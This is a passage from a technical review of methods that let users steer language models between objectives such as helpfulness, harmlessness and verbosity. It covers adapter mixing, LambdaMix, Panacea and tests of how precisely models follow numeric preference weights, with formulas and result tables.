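In the wasp example, if the original model writes the bare instructions, the careful instructions and the refusal equally often and β is 0.5, the mixture at equal weights writes the careful instructions 91% of the time, as it should. But this requires each specialist to give its worst answer a probability of about one in nine million, and no ordinary training run could set that accurately. If each specialist gave its worst answer a 1% chance, the mixture would write the careful instructions only 3% of the time and otherwise pick the bare instructions or the refusal.

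Wang, Kidambi and colleagues prove that combining specialists comes close to the best trade-offs when the best models for the separate rewards are similar, and that it can fail when they aren't. In those cases the model has to train on mixes of the rewards.

### Making the changes add up

Averaging is also imperfect because a model's output isn't a linear function of its parameters. Suppose an output is the square of a single parameter that starts at 1. Raising the parameter by 0.5 for helpfulness adds 1.25 to the output, and so does raising it by 0.5 for brevity, but making both changes adds 3 rather than 2.5.

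Erdogan avoids this by training in the model's tangent space, which replaces the model with its straight-line approximation around the starting parameters θ0:

output(x; θ0 + Δ) ≈ output(x; θ0) + J(x)·Δ

J(x) holds the slope of the output with respect to each parameter. In the toy example the slope is 2, so each change adds 1 and both together add 2. Erdogan runs DPO once per objective on this approximation and combines the resulting changes, τ:

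θ(λ) = θ0 + λ1·τ_help + λ2·τ_verb

The coefficients λ don't have to sum to one, so a user can raise one without lowering the other.

Erdogan tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 6,000 comparisons each for helpfulness and verbosity. In one sweep, the helpfulness coefficient stayed at 1 while the verbosity coefficient rose from 0 to 5. Directions trained with ordinary DPO gave erratic results, and helpfulness dropped a lot at some settings. The tangent-space directions changed the scores smoothly and produced higher helpfulness at similar or lower verbosity.

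Training took about 3.5 hours per objective instead of 2.5 on the same graphics card. The generated answers came from only 100 prompts, and Erdogan didn't compare the method with a prompt-conditioned model.

### Training the mixtures themselves

Conditional Language Policy, by Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, uses almost the same averaging formula as Rewarded Soups but trains at random mixes, so the intermediate models improve too. The developers choose a part S of the model to depend on the weights, and all mixes share the rest:

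θ_S(w) = (1 − β) × (w1·θ_S1 + … + wk·θ_Sk) + β·θ_S,ref

θ_S,ref is that part of the original model. Here β comes from a second number that the user can set, which says how close to stay to the original model.

Wang, Kidambi and colleagues tried making S the whole model, only the attention layers (which pass information between tokens) or only the last layer. They trained their prompt-conditioned baseline with the same objective, number of steps and simple reinforcement learning algorithm (REINFORCE). Most of these tests used a small T5 model (220 million parameters) to summarise news articles.

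The parameter-conditioned and prompt-conditioned models mostly had better trade-offs than Rewarded Soups, so training on mixes of rewards helped either way. Changing the reward weights moved the scores along a wide, evenly spaced front in the whole-model and attention-layer versions, but the fronts of the last-layer and prompt versions largely collapsed. Rewarded Soups did best when all the weight was on one reward, because it then consists of a single model trained for that reward.

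Panacea, the method of Zhong and colleagues, uses one adapter for all the objectives. It writes the adapter as a product of three matrices:

W = W0 + U·Σ·Vᵀ

Σ = diag( σ1, …, σk, s·w1, …, s·wm )

Each column of U and the matching column of V describe one direction in which the adapter can change the layer. The matching number in Σ, called a singular value, sets the strength of that change. Training fixes the first k values for all users, and the last m are the user's weights multiplied by a learned scale s. If s is 0.01, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 become singular values of 0.008 and 0.002. Each layer needs its own scale because the ordinary singular values in the experiments ranged from about 0.01 down to 0.00001.

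Panacea can also train on the Tchebycheff rule instead of the weighted sum. Under this rule, training aims to minimize the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. Suppose the ideal in the wasp example is 10 on both objectives, with weights of 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.75 on harmlessness. The careful instructions fall short by 3 on each objective, so their largest weighted shortfall is 2.25, the same as the refusal's. For answer C, the advice to call a pest controller, it is 1.5, so this rule selects answer C, which no weighted sum could do.

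COS-DPO sits between the prompt and the parameters. It places learned embeddings (the lists of numbers that normally represent words inside the model) before the user's text and turns the weights into a mask on them:

prefix(w) = M(w) applied to P

P is the learned prefix, and M(w) is the mask that a small network computes from the objective weights. An earlier version, *HyperDPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues), describes the method as extending DPO to several objectives with a hypernetwork, a network that produces settings for another network. The main model's parameters don't depend on the objective weights, but the model receives those weights as continuous values, so it doesn't have to learn what "0.37" means as text.

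### LambdaMix

LambdaMix, the method of Karouzos and Aletras, trains one adapter per objective and mixes them with the user's weights:

W(λ) = W0 + (α/r) × ( λ1·B1·A1 + λ2·B2·A2 )

Here r is the adapters' rank and α is a fixed scale. The same weights then decide which answers the training rewards. One round of training goes like this:

1. The program picks preference weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and mixes the adapters in those proportions.
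2. The mixed model writes eight answers to each prompt.
3. Reward models score every answer on both objectives. The program rescales each objective's scores within the group of eight to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
4. It adds up the rescaled scores with the same weights, 0.8 and 0.2.
5. It trains the adapters to make the answers with higher sums more likely, using group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that judges each answer against others to the same prompt.

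Both adapters learn from both objectives whenever both weights are above zero, so neither has to work alone as a specialist.

The rescaling stops a reward with large numbers from dominating, but it also changes what the weights mean. Eight answers about boiling an egg may differ slightly in harmlessness, and rescaling makes those differences as large as the differences in helpfulness. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that training therefore may not follow a fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

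On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's span was more than six times the prompt-conditioned model's in helpfulness and more than five times in harmlessness. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 in helpfulness and 8.487 in harmlessness, higher on both than the prompt-conditioned model (5.380 and 8.164) and all ten specialists trained for fixed mixes. The next table covers all four models on this task, with helpfulness before the slash and harmlessness after it.

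| Model | Span, LambdaMix | Span, prompt | Reversals, LambdaMix | Reversals, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.787 / 0.319 | 0.476 / 0.153 | 0 / 3 | 6 / 3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.931 / 1.982 | 0.300 / 0.379 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.108 / 1.684 | 0.418 / 1.205 | 1 / 0 | 5 / 1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 3.743 / 4.939 | 0.432 / 0.459 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 5 |

LambdaMix's advantage varies a lot between models. On the smallest model, LambdaMix and the prompt-conditioned model each had three cases where raising the harmlessness weight lowered the harmlessness score. On the largest, the prompt-conditioned model's harmlessness span was 72% of LambdaMix's, so a prompt can work fairly well for some objectives.

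Karouzos and Aletras also tested two other tasks: solving maths problems with formatting instructions, which trades accuracy against compliance, and rewriting comments, which trades keeping the wording against hiding clues about the writer. The table gives hypervolumes, which aren't comparable between tasks. The last column shows the results for a router, which picks among specialists' adapters and a merged version of them.

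| Task | Model | LambdaMix | LambdaMix without rescaling | Prompt | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | Qwen3-4B | **0.7913** | 0.7678 | 0.7466 | 0.7580 |
| Helpful and harmless | Qwen3.5-9B | **0.8735** | 0.8481 | 0.7760 | 0.7602 |
| Helpful and harmless | Qwen3.6-27B | **0.8547** | 0.8271 | 0.7962 | 0.7657 |
| Helpful and harmless | Olmo 3 7B | 0.7625 | 0.7030 | 0.4402 | **0.7844** |
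| Maths | Qwen3-4B | 0.6558 | **0.7372** | 0.5335 | 0.5812 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-9B | **0.8099** | 0.7587 | 0.5217 | 0.6862 |
| Maths | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.8895 | **0.8978** | 0.5722 | 0.8233 |
| Maths | Olmo 3 7B | 0.5291 | 0.5136 | 0.4039 | **0.5581** |
| Rewriting | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3858 | **0.4378** | 0.3318 | 0.4293 |
| Rewriting | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.4464 | **0.4552** | 0.3529 | 0.3681 |

LambdaMix beat the prompt-conditioned model in every row, but the router won both times on Olmo. The router's spans on helpfulness and harmlessness were also wider there than LambdaMix's (6.110 and 6.638), with a single reversal. Training specialists separately and combining them afterwards can therefore still beat training the adapters together, though the router method needs three training stages, two for the specialists and one for the router.

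Rescaling helped on helpfulness and harmlessness for all four models, but it hurt in both rewriting tests and on two of the four maths models. On Qwen3.5-9B, the rescaled version scored below even Panacea on rewriting (0.3858 against 0.3947). Developers would therefore have to try both versions on a new task.

### How much of the gain comes from the mixing?

Karouzos and Aletras tested what mixing contributes by holding parts of LambdaMix constant, using the same adapters, starting values and training budget. In "mixture only", the adapter mixture varies during training but the rewards always count equally. In "rewards only", the reward weights vary but the adapters are always mixed equally.

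| Training on Qwen3.5-9B | Hypervolume | Span, helpfulness | Span, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Mixture only | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Rewards only | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Both fixed | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

The model hardly responded to the weights unless the mixture and the rewards varied together. If only the mixture varies, training pushes every mixture towards the same balance. If only the rewards vary, the model has no input indicating which weights apply, so it learns a compromise. This is good evidence that LambdaMix's wide span comes from matching the mixture to the rewards.

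The hypervolumes are harder to credit to the mixing. The version with both parts fixed trained only on equal weights, yet it beat every baseline, including the prompt-conditioned model at 0.7760. Nearly half of LambdaMix's lead over the prompt-conditioned model was therefore already present with the weights fixed. An ordinary specialist at equal weights had the same training goal as the version with both parts fixed, but it scored 5.040 and 7.747, which gives a hypervolume of about 0.73.

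Something else in the adapter set-up must have helped. LambdaMix has two adapters, while the specialist has one, and the entries of its matrix A start between -0.35 and 0.35. Larger entries in A make each training step change the model more. Karouzos and Aletras report these starting values for LambdaMix but not for the prompt-conditioned baseline, so the baseline may have started with smaller entries and trained more slowly.

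Panacea looks undertrained in the same study. On helpfulness and harmlessness, its hypervolume was within 0.013 of the untrained base model's on all four models. The training settings may explain this. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. If Panacea used the shared learning rate, which starts at one millionth and falls during the 500 steps, none of its parameters moved by much more than 0.00025. Its scale s started at zero and multiplies U and V, whose entries are about 0.02. By a rough calculation, each direction in Panacea's adapter could change a layer only about 1/500 as much as a direction in LambdaMix's.

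### Has any study tested both fairly?

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also compared the two approaches, but its number sets a risk level instead of mixing objectives. At 0.2, the model is trained to raise the average score of its worst 20% of answers. In the parameter approach, a small network turns this number into mixing weights for several sets of parameters. The models were trained at five risk levels, and the parameter versions did better overall than the prompt version.

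| Study | Base models | Training | How it drew the numbers | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Kidambi and colleagues | T5, mostly 220 million parameters | REINFORCE for both | At random | Parameters, by range |
| Liu and colleagues | Pythia, 70 million | One policy-gradient method for both | From the same five risk levels | Parameters |
| Karouzos and Aletras | Qwen, 4 to 27 billion, and Olmo, 7 billion | GRPO for both | On a fixed schedule for LambdaMix | Parameters |
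| Lee and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion | PPO for MAESTRO, a longer run for Panacea | With an adversary for MAESTRO, from a fixed distribution for Panacea | Prompt |

The two studies with the most closely matched training use models too small to test prompting well. A model with 70 million parameters may not reliably use a number in its prompt, a problem that putting the number in the parameters avoids. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues found that a larger prompt-conditioned model collapsed less, so the gap between the two methods may shrink as models get larger.

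MAESTRO differs from Panacea in how it draws the mixes as well as in where it puts them. Panacea draws them evenly, with extra draws at the extremes. Lee and colleagues' result shows that a well-trained prompt-conditioned model can beat a parameter-conditioned one, but it doesn't show that the prompt is the better place for the numbers. Training Panacea with the adversary would have separated the two effects.

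The schedule in LambdaMix is based on four mixes: all the weight on one objective, all of it on the other, equal weights, and one random draw. The schedule starts with the mixes near 50/50 and spreads them outwards, and by step 30 of 500 the most extreme mixes are at about 97.5% and 2.5%. From then on, about half of the updates train the model at or near the extremes, which should help with span. Karouzos and Aletras describe the schedule only for LambdaMix.

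Their prompt-conditioned baseline also had awkward instructions. The program ends the prompt with a line such as

`Priorities for this response (weights sum to 1): pku_helpfulness 0.8, pku_harmlessness 0.2.`

The prompt doesn't explain the labels, and on the maths problems one of them is `ifeval_constraint`. Lee and colleagues found that MAESTRO's range narrowed at the extremes when they left out the descriptions of the objectives. On the rewriting task, the prompt also asks for a "balanced operating point" at every setting, which contradicts weights of 1 and 0. All the methods received that request, but it probably most harms those that also receive the weights as text. Karouzos and Aletras report no search over prompts or learning rates for the baselines, whereas Wang, Kidambi and colleagues did select their prompt format.

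The studies agree more than their main claims suggest. On helpfulness and harmlessness, Karouzos and Aletras's prompt-conditioned model had a higher hypervolume than linearly merged specialists on all three Qwen models (for example, 0.7760 against 0.7426 on Qwen3.5-9B). Lee and colleagues found the same advantage on their assistant tasks. In Karouzos and Aletras's study, however, the merged specialists did better on helpfulness and harmlessness with Olmo, and on the maths problems with all four models.

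No study compares prompt and parameter conditioning on a recent model with the same draws and a properly tuned prompt. The evidence that parameter conditioning gives a wider range is still fairly strong, because it comes from three separate teams and there is a plausible mechanism. In LambdaMix, the preference weights change layers throughout the model for every token it writes. In the prompt, the numbers are a few tokens among many, and Lee and colleagues suggest that they compete with the rest of the text when prompts are long. The evidence that parameter conditioning gives better trade-offs is weaker, given the results of the fixed version of LambdaMix.

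The two routes can also be combined. The formula for Conditional Language Policy allows the preference weights to go into the prompt as well, and Lee and colleagues regard extra conditioning components as complementary to their training method.

### Storage and training

For Qwen3.5-9B, Karouzos and Aletras count what each approach needs to offer a choice of mixes:

| Method | Training runs | Answers written during training | Stored adapter parameters | Mixes on offer |
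|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any |
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Merged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any |
| Router over specialists | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | Any |
| Separate specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 |

Even the largest of these adds less than 0.4% to a model with 9 billion parameters, so storage is a weak argument against adapters. Storage matters more for the whole-model version of Conditional Language Policy, which keeps a full copy of the model for each objective. In Liu and colleagues' tests, conditioning the attention layers added 1.05% to the model's parameters and took as long to train as prompt conditioning, about 1.4 hours per 1,000 updates.

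Any method that runs several models for each token is slower for the user. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues found that blending the outputs of two models at every step took almost twice as long as their own method. PARM also needs a second model during generation, a reward model that takes the preference weights as input and guides a frozen language model.

### Serving users with different mixes

A server processes requests from many users in a batch, which works best when all the requests use the same parameters. Prompt conditioning keeps the parameters the same for every user, since only the text differs.

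With parameter conditioning, it depends on how the server applies the weights. If it merges the adapters into the model first, as Karouzos and Aletras suggest for a fixed preference, each mix becomes a separate model and its users can share a batch only with each other. The server can also keep the adapters separate and compute, for a layer's input x,

output = W0·x + λ1·B1·(A1·x) + λ2·B2·(A2·x)

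With one adapter per objective, the server can compute a layer's output as Wx + λ1B1(A1x) + λ2B2(A2x), leaving out the fixed scale. Here x is the layer's input, W is the base model's matrix, and each pair of A and B matrices is an adapter. The first term is the same calculation for everyone, and λ1 and λ2 can differ from user to user. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and two rank-8 adapters, the extra terms add about 0.8% to the multiplications. The same method works for Panacea, where each user's weights enter as a few singular values. Merged full-size specialists would need much more computation, because the server would have to multiply by a whole matrix for each objective.

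Servers also save work by storing the results of processing text that several requests share, such as a long document. These results depend on the model's parameters, so two users with different LambdaMix weights can't share them. With prompt conditioning, users with different preferences can share them if the numbers come after the shared text, but not if the numbers come first, as in MAESTRO's prefix.

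### Access through an API

Many people use language models through an API that accepts and returns text. If the numbers are in the prompt, a user can change them without any special feature from the provider, as long as the model has been trained to follow them. If the numbers are applied to the model's parameters, either the provider must add a separate setting or the user must run the model and its adapters.

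That separate setting helps when a developer wants to keep the trade-off fixed, since text in the user's message can't change λ. Numbers in a prompt lack this protection, as the attacks on prompt-based steering showed.

### Adding an objective

Merged specialists are the easiest to extend to a new reward. The developer trains one new specialist from the same starting model, leaves the old ones unchanged and merges all three with three weights instead of two. Erdogan's method works the same way, with a new direction in place of the new specialist. Neither method guarantees good three-way mixtures, because neither trains on them.

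A prompt-conditioned model usually needs more training to handle a new objective, although MAESTRO followed a renamed objective to some extent without it. Parameter methods cannot do this, because a new objective has no adapter or singular value until someone trains one.

In Panacea, each new objective adds one singular value and its directions to every adapted layer, and the model then has to train on mixes that include the new objective. Zhong and colleagues trained single models this way with up to ten objectives. To handle a third objective, LambdaMix would need a third adapter trained alongside the other two, and Karouzos and Aletras have tested it only with two objectives.

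## How closely do answers follow the numbers a user enters?

A user who raises a quality's weight from 0.5 to 0.8 expects more of that quality in the next answer. But its score might not rise, might rise by an amount the user couldn't have predicted, or might rise on average but not for this question. The model may also never have seen a similar setting in training. Most published tests check only whether average scores move in the right direction.

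Models trained to read the numbers do fairly well on that test. Multi-objective control kept the average scores in the same order as the weights on both of its two-objective tasks. The prompt-conditioned baseline of Karouzos and Aletras did worse, with scores on each objective moving the wrong way in one to six of ten steps.

An average can rise while many answers get worse. If a higher helpfulness weight improves 60 answers by one point each and worsens 40 by half a point, the average over 100 questions rises by 0.4, but 40% of users get less of what they asked for. The marketing question in the LambdaMix test is an example.

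### What a weight of 0.8 asks for

During training, a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness makes one point of helpfulness worth four points of harmlessness, a ratio of 4 to 1. The ratio rises to 9 to 1 when the helpfulness weight is 0.9, and to 19 to 1 at 0.95. The same increase in weight therefore changes the ratio much more near the top of the scale than in the middle, where going from 0.5 to 0.6 only raises it from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1.

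The table applies this to the five answers about the wasps' nest. The last column multiplies every harmlessness score by three, as if another reward model had used a wider scale.

| Weight on helpfulness | Harmlessness points per helpfulness point | Best answer | Its helpfulness (1 to 9) | Best answer, wider harmlessness scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | D. Refusal | 1 | D. Refusal |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | B. Careful instructions | 7 | D. Refusal |
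| 0.6 | 1.5 | B. Careful instructions | 7 | B. Careful instructions |
| 0.8 | 4 | A. Bare instructions | 9 | B. Careful instructions |

If "80% helpful" meant four fifths of the way from the least to the most helpful answer, the score would be 7.4, which no answer in the table has. A user who enters a weight of 0.8 gets either the most helpful answer or the careful one, depending on a scale they never see.

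The linear mapping that Yang and colleagues tried for Rewards-in-Context is this literal reading, and it gave worse trade-offs than their other mappings.

### How far the answer moves

Even when a user states an amount, models tend to miss it and also change other things. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They asked models from OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Qwen to rewrite texts, then scored the results from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They used fixed formulas so that a scorer's taste wouldn't affect the results.

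Each of the 2,048 requests named three of the four properties. The prompt described changes in words rather than numbers, using "slightly" for a change below 0.2 and "much" for one above 0.5. The models had no special training for the task.

- Miscalibration is the overshoot or undershoot along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- The side-effect score is the share of the actual movement that went at right angles to the request. (The paper calls it orthogonality.)

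Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants difficulty to rise by 0.4 with formality unchanged. The rewrite scores 0.6 on difficulty and 0.7 on formality. Difficulty is 0.1 short of its target, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Both properties rose by 0.3, a straight-line distance of 0.42, so the side-effect score is the unrequested change in formality divided by that distance, 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

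The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median side-effect score of 0.718, meaning its typical rewrite changed the text about as much in unrequested ways as in the requested one. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change (median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama to 0.455 for a 70-billion-parameter one) but had nearly as many side effects.

Many side effects followed natural correlations. When a request asked for harder text and didn't mention formality, Llama 3.3 70B also made the text more formal. Its median distance from the target was 0.404 for requests that followed this correlation, such as harder and more formal, and 0.535 for requests that went against it. "More helpful but less verbose" also goes against a correlation, so a user of directional preference alignment who requests it is asking for the more difficult kind of change.

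Better prompt wording helped only partly. Adding specific instructions and dropping the line that told the model to change nothing else cut the 8-billion-parameter model's miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Some prompts also reduced side effects, but the side effects stayed severe. Picking the best of several rewrites reduced both miscalibration and side effects, but each doubling of the number of rewrites lowered the median distance by at most 0.031.

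Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train that model on requests about difficulty and formality, penalizing distance from the target. The average distance fell from 0.300 to 0.119. The untrained model reached only 0.210 even when the program picked the best of 128 attempts. The gain came from getting closer to the requested amounts, since the average side-effect score rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160.

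They also report that training reduced the gap in side effects between requests that follow the correlation and requests that oppose it from 0.114 to 0.005, and take this as a sign of more independent control. But the gap closed mainly because the score got worse for requests that follow the correlation (0.216 to 0.322). It barely improved for requests that oppose it (0.330 to 0.317).

Models trained on preference numbers may do better than this, as may current models, since those tested date from 2023 to 2025. But tests of preference-conditioned models mostly score only the objectives in the vector, so they would miss side effects on anything else. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, for example, the helpfulness score rewards thorough, detailed answers, so a user who moves weight from helpfulness to humour may also get a shorter answer, despite entering no number for length.

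### Aiming at exact scores

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*. The user requests a whole-number score from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities, and an answer succeeds only if a reward model gives it all five requested scores. The qualities are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity for general questions, and five others, such as readability, for programming questions.

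Their method, Pre-Control, changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes at each token. A small added network, V, reads the hidden state h of the last layer partway through an answer and predicts the score of the finished answer. The program then adjusts the hidden state in small steps:

h ← h − α × gradient of ( V(h) − τ )²

Here τ is the target, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and α is the step size. Suppose the user wants a verbosity of 2 out of 4, so τ is 0.5. The steps lower V's prediction if it is 0.75 and raise it if it is 0.3, stopping when it is close enough to 0.5. With five qualities, the program adds up the five squared gaps between prediction and target.

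The simplest baseline put the five target scores in the system prompt and defined each quality and the scale. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-3B on questions where the model's ordinary answer had missed the target. "Total miss" is the sum of the gaps on the five qualities, averaged over the answers.

| Questions | Target scores | Exact hits, prompt | Exact hits, editing | Total miss, ordinary answer | Total miss, prompt | Total miss, editing |
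|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.39% | 7.96% | 2.19 | 2.17 | 2.16 |
| General | 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 1.20% | 1.81% | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3.02 |
| General | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.47% | 6.60% | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.63 |
| Programming | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.80% | 17.46% | 2.29 | 2.21 | 2.08 |
| Programming | 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 | 1.85% | 2.77% | 2.24 | 2.23 | 2.17 |
| Programming | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 6.06% | 30.68% | 2.95 | 2.85 | 1.95 |

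Exact hits are a strict measure, because a model that got each quality right 60% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 8% of the time. The total miss is more informative. Stating the target in the prompt reduced it by at most 0.10 points in any of the twelve tests on Llama and a second small model, Phi-4-mini, and increased it slightly in one. These models evidently made almost no use of the numbers.

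On programming questions, editing did much better when the target was the same for every quality. For uneven targets such as 2, 3, 3, 2, 3, its success rate was below 3% with both models. Such combinations may be rare, or the five scores, like difficulty and formality, may be hard to change separately.

Zhang and colleagues didn't train the prompted models to follow scores, so their results provide little evidence of how precisely Rewards-in-Context or SteerLM follows them. A SteerLM model would have been the obvious comparison because it is trained on this kind of prompt. They also don't report how often a plain second attempt would hit the target, so some of the few hits from prompting may be luck.

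The network V also only approximates the reward model, and an answer that matches the target scores exactly can still be wrong if the reward model misjudges it. In one example, a user asks for a command to create a user in Airflow, a program that schedules data tasks. The ordinary answer scored 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, and editing added explanations that brought it to the target of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2. The edited answer got full marks for correctness, but its commands probably wouldn't run as written, because it pairs a database command from version 2 of Airflow with a user command from version 1.

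Editing takes little compute (training V took 0.34 GPU hours on the general questions), but it requires access to the model's internal states, which users of a text API don't have.

### Directions outside the trained range

Training covers only some of the settings a user can enter. This is a minor problem for weights that sum to one, because a model can train on mixes from the whole range, as in multi-objective control. The problem is larger for directions. Wang and colleagues trained only on angles between −45° and 0°, but users can enter any angle.

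Mao and colleagues call the untrained part the preference coverage gap, and propose a fix that needs no retraining. Their method, Robust Preference Selection, uses what they call directional neighborhood consensus:

1. The program picks five directions within 30° of the one the user requested.
2. The model writes one answer for each of the five.
3. A reward model scores all five answers against the direction the user requested.
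4. The user gets the answer with the highest score.

The idea is that the model writes better answers for preference directions closer to those in its training, and that one of these answers will suit the user better than one written for an unfamiliar direction. Despite the method's name, it doesn't involve a vote among the answers.

Mao and colleagues prove that this method beats writing five answers for the requested direction and keeping the best if two conditions hold. First, answers written for each neighbouring direction must tend to score higher on that direction than answers written for the requested direction score on theirs. Second, an answer's score must change little between nearby directions.

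The first condition compares scores measured in different directions, which can differ even when the answer is the same. An answer with 50 for helpfulness and 50 for verbosity gets a reward of 50 at 0°, 68 at 30° and 71 at 45°. The proof only works if the neighbours' advantage is larger than shifts like this. The user cares about how the neighbours' answers score in the requested direction, which has to be measured by experiment. The supporting check found correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between answers' scores in two directions, but those directions were only 5° or 10° apart, while the method allows 30°.

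Both approaches generated five answers per question, and GPT-4o-mini, shown the two weights, judged which final answer fitted them better. The tests covered three models with 7 billion parameters, three datasets and eight directions from +10° to +45°. With the neighbourhood method, the released directional model won 59% to 60% of the time on average, depending on the dataset. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, it won 53% to 58% of the time.

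The table shows the directional model's results on UltraFeedback prompts and the calculated share of each neighbourhood that lies in the range Wang and colleagues trained on.

| Requested direction | Neighbourhood | Share inside the trained range | Win rate, GPT-4o-mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10° | −20° to +40° | a third | 55.1% | 53.4% |
| +20° | −10° to +50° | a sixth | 53.4% | 53.6% |
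| +30° | 0° to +60° | only the edge | 59.3% | 51.3% |
| +45° | +15° to +75° | none | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The method's gains are largest at +45°, where none of the neighbours is a trained direction, so better-trained neighbours can't directly explain those gains. The real overlap may be even smaller, because the prompt format that Mao and colleagues describe only allows weights from 0 to 100, which rules out negative weights on verbosity.

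A simpler explanation is that five different prompts probably produce more varied answers than one prompt used five times, and the best of a varied set tends to score higher. Results from the other two models fit this explanation, since neither had trained on directions and the method still won slightly more than half the time. Its win rate with Zephyr-β, the DPO model, averaged 52% to 53%.

The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct, the third model, are harder to explain. At +45° the method won 94.3% of the time on HelpSteer2 but 52.4% on UltraFeedback. Some difference between the datasets must matter a great deal, but the paper doesn't identify it. The paper also gives two different averages for this model on HelpSteer2, 65.4% and 67.3%.

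People also judged some of the HelpSteer2 answers. For the directional model, they preferred the neighbourhood method's answer 50.6% of the time at +20° and 72.1% at +45°. The workers earned one cent per comparison, which is little pay for reading two long answers. Their instructions described verbosity as an appropriate length, neither too short nor needlessly long. A positive weight on verbosity rewards extra words, but workers who followed these instructions wouldn't have rewarded them.

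In the test on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the method took about 17 seconds per answer, as long as the five-answer baseline. It requires five times the work of an ordinary reply, plus the scoring, and the reward model must be available when the user asks.

Nobody compared the directional model's scores inside and outside its range, so its win rates against a five-answer baseline don't measure how badly it does outside that range. All eight directions were also on the side that favours longer answers. Someone who wants a three-word reply needs a direction steeper than −45°, and neither Wang and colleagues nor Mao and colleagues tested one.

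### Rewording the numbers

Each method trains on one way of writing the numbers. Lee and colleagues use percentages, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", Wang and colleagues use decimals, and RLHFlow uses whole numbers. A user might instead write "four parts harmless to one part helpful", put helpfulness first, or enter 0.83 into a model trained only on numbers with one decimal place. There seems to be no comparison of decimals and whole numbers.

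No published study appears to test a trained preference-conditioned model on reworded or reformatted numbers, and the closest evidence is indirect. MAESTRO's range narrowed without the descriptions of the objectives, so the text around the numbers matters. MAESTRO still responded when the prompt named a different objective, so it hadn't just memorised one sentence. In tests by Chang and colleagues, wording changed an untrained model's miscalibration by a third, but they say they did not vary prompt formatting.

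### When the numbers and the words disagree

A user might set a direction that favours long answers and then write "be brief". There seems to be no published test of this conflict. The closest is by Castillo and colleagues, who used text written to cancel a steering instruction. It removed 15% to 27% of the instruction's effect in their two trained versions of Pythia. But that text was an attack, and the model arguably should follow an ordinary request for brevity.

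The reward model's input includes the user's whole question, so if the question says "be brief", a long answer should get a somewhat lower helpfulness score during training for ignoring the request. This is especially likely in directional preference alignment, where one of the four ratings behind the helpfulness score is for following instructions.

The verbosity score may also depend on the request. HelpSteer2, the successor to the dataset behind that score, defines verbosity as the amount of detail "relative to what is asked for in the prompt". Suppose a user sets the direction to (0.8, −0.6) and asks for a 2,000-word essay, and the model could write either the essay or a short summary. The scores below are invented.

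| How the reward model counts verbosity | Essay (helpfulness, verbosity) | Reward | Summary (helpfulness, verbosity) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By length alone | 85, 90 | 14 | 50, 40 | **16** |
| Relative to the request | 85, 50 | **38** | 50, 20 | 28 |

The answer follows the numbers in the first row and the words in the second. Which row is more accurate depends on how the annotators applied the definition and what the reward model learned from them.

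A simple test could show how written instructions and the preference vector together affect answer length. Researchers could ask a trained model three versions of each question (unchanged, with "be brief" added, and with "explain at length" added) at each of five preference directions, then count the words in the answers. If the added sentence changes the length by about the same amount at every direction, the two effects are additive. If the direction no longer affects length once the sentence is there, the written instruction overrides the vector.

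## What are users in practice able to specify?

A user of a preference-conditioned model can usually set two or three numbers whose meanings the developer has already chosen. The table lists what the main prompt-based methods let a user set.

| Method | What the user can set | Format and range |
|---|---|---|
| SteerLM, as used in *HelpSteer* | Nine attributes, such as correctness and toxicity | A whole-number target for each, from 0 to 4 |
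| Rewards-in-Context | Two or three of harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, or two scores for summaries | Weights that sum to one, which a program turns into targets between about −4 and 4 |
| Directional preference alignment | Helpfulness and verbosity | A direction between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71) |
| Controllable preference optimization | Any of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | A whole-number target for each, from 1 to 5 |
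| Multi-objective online DPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness, or two scores for summaries | Weights that sum to one, with one decimal place |
| Multi-objective control | Two or three of humour, helpfulness and harmlessness | Weights that sum to one |
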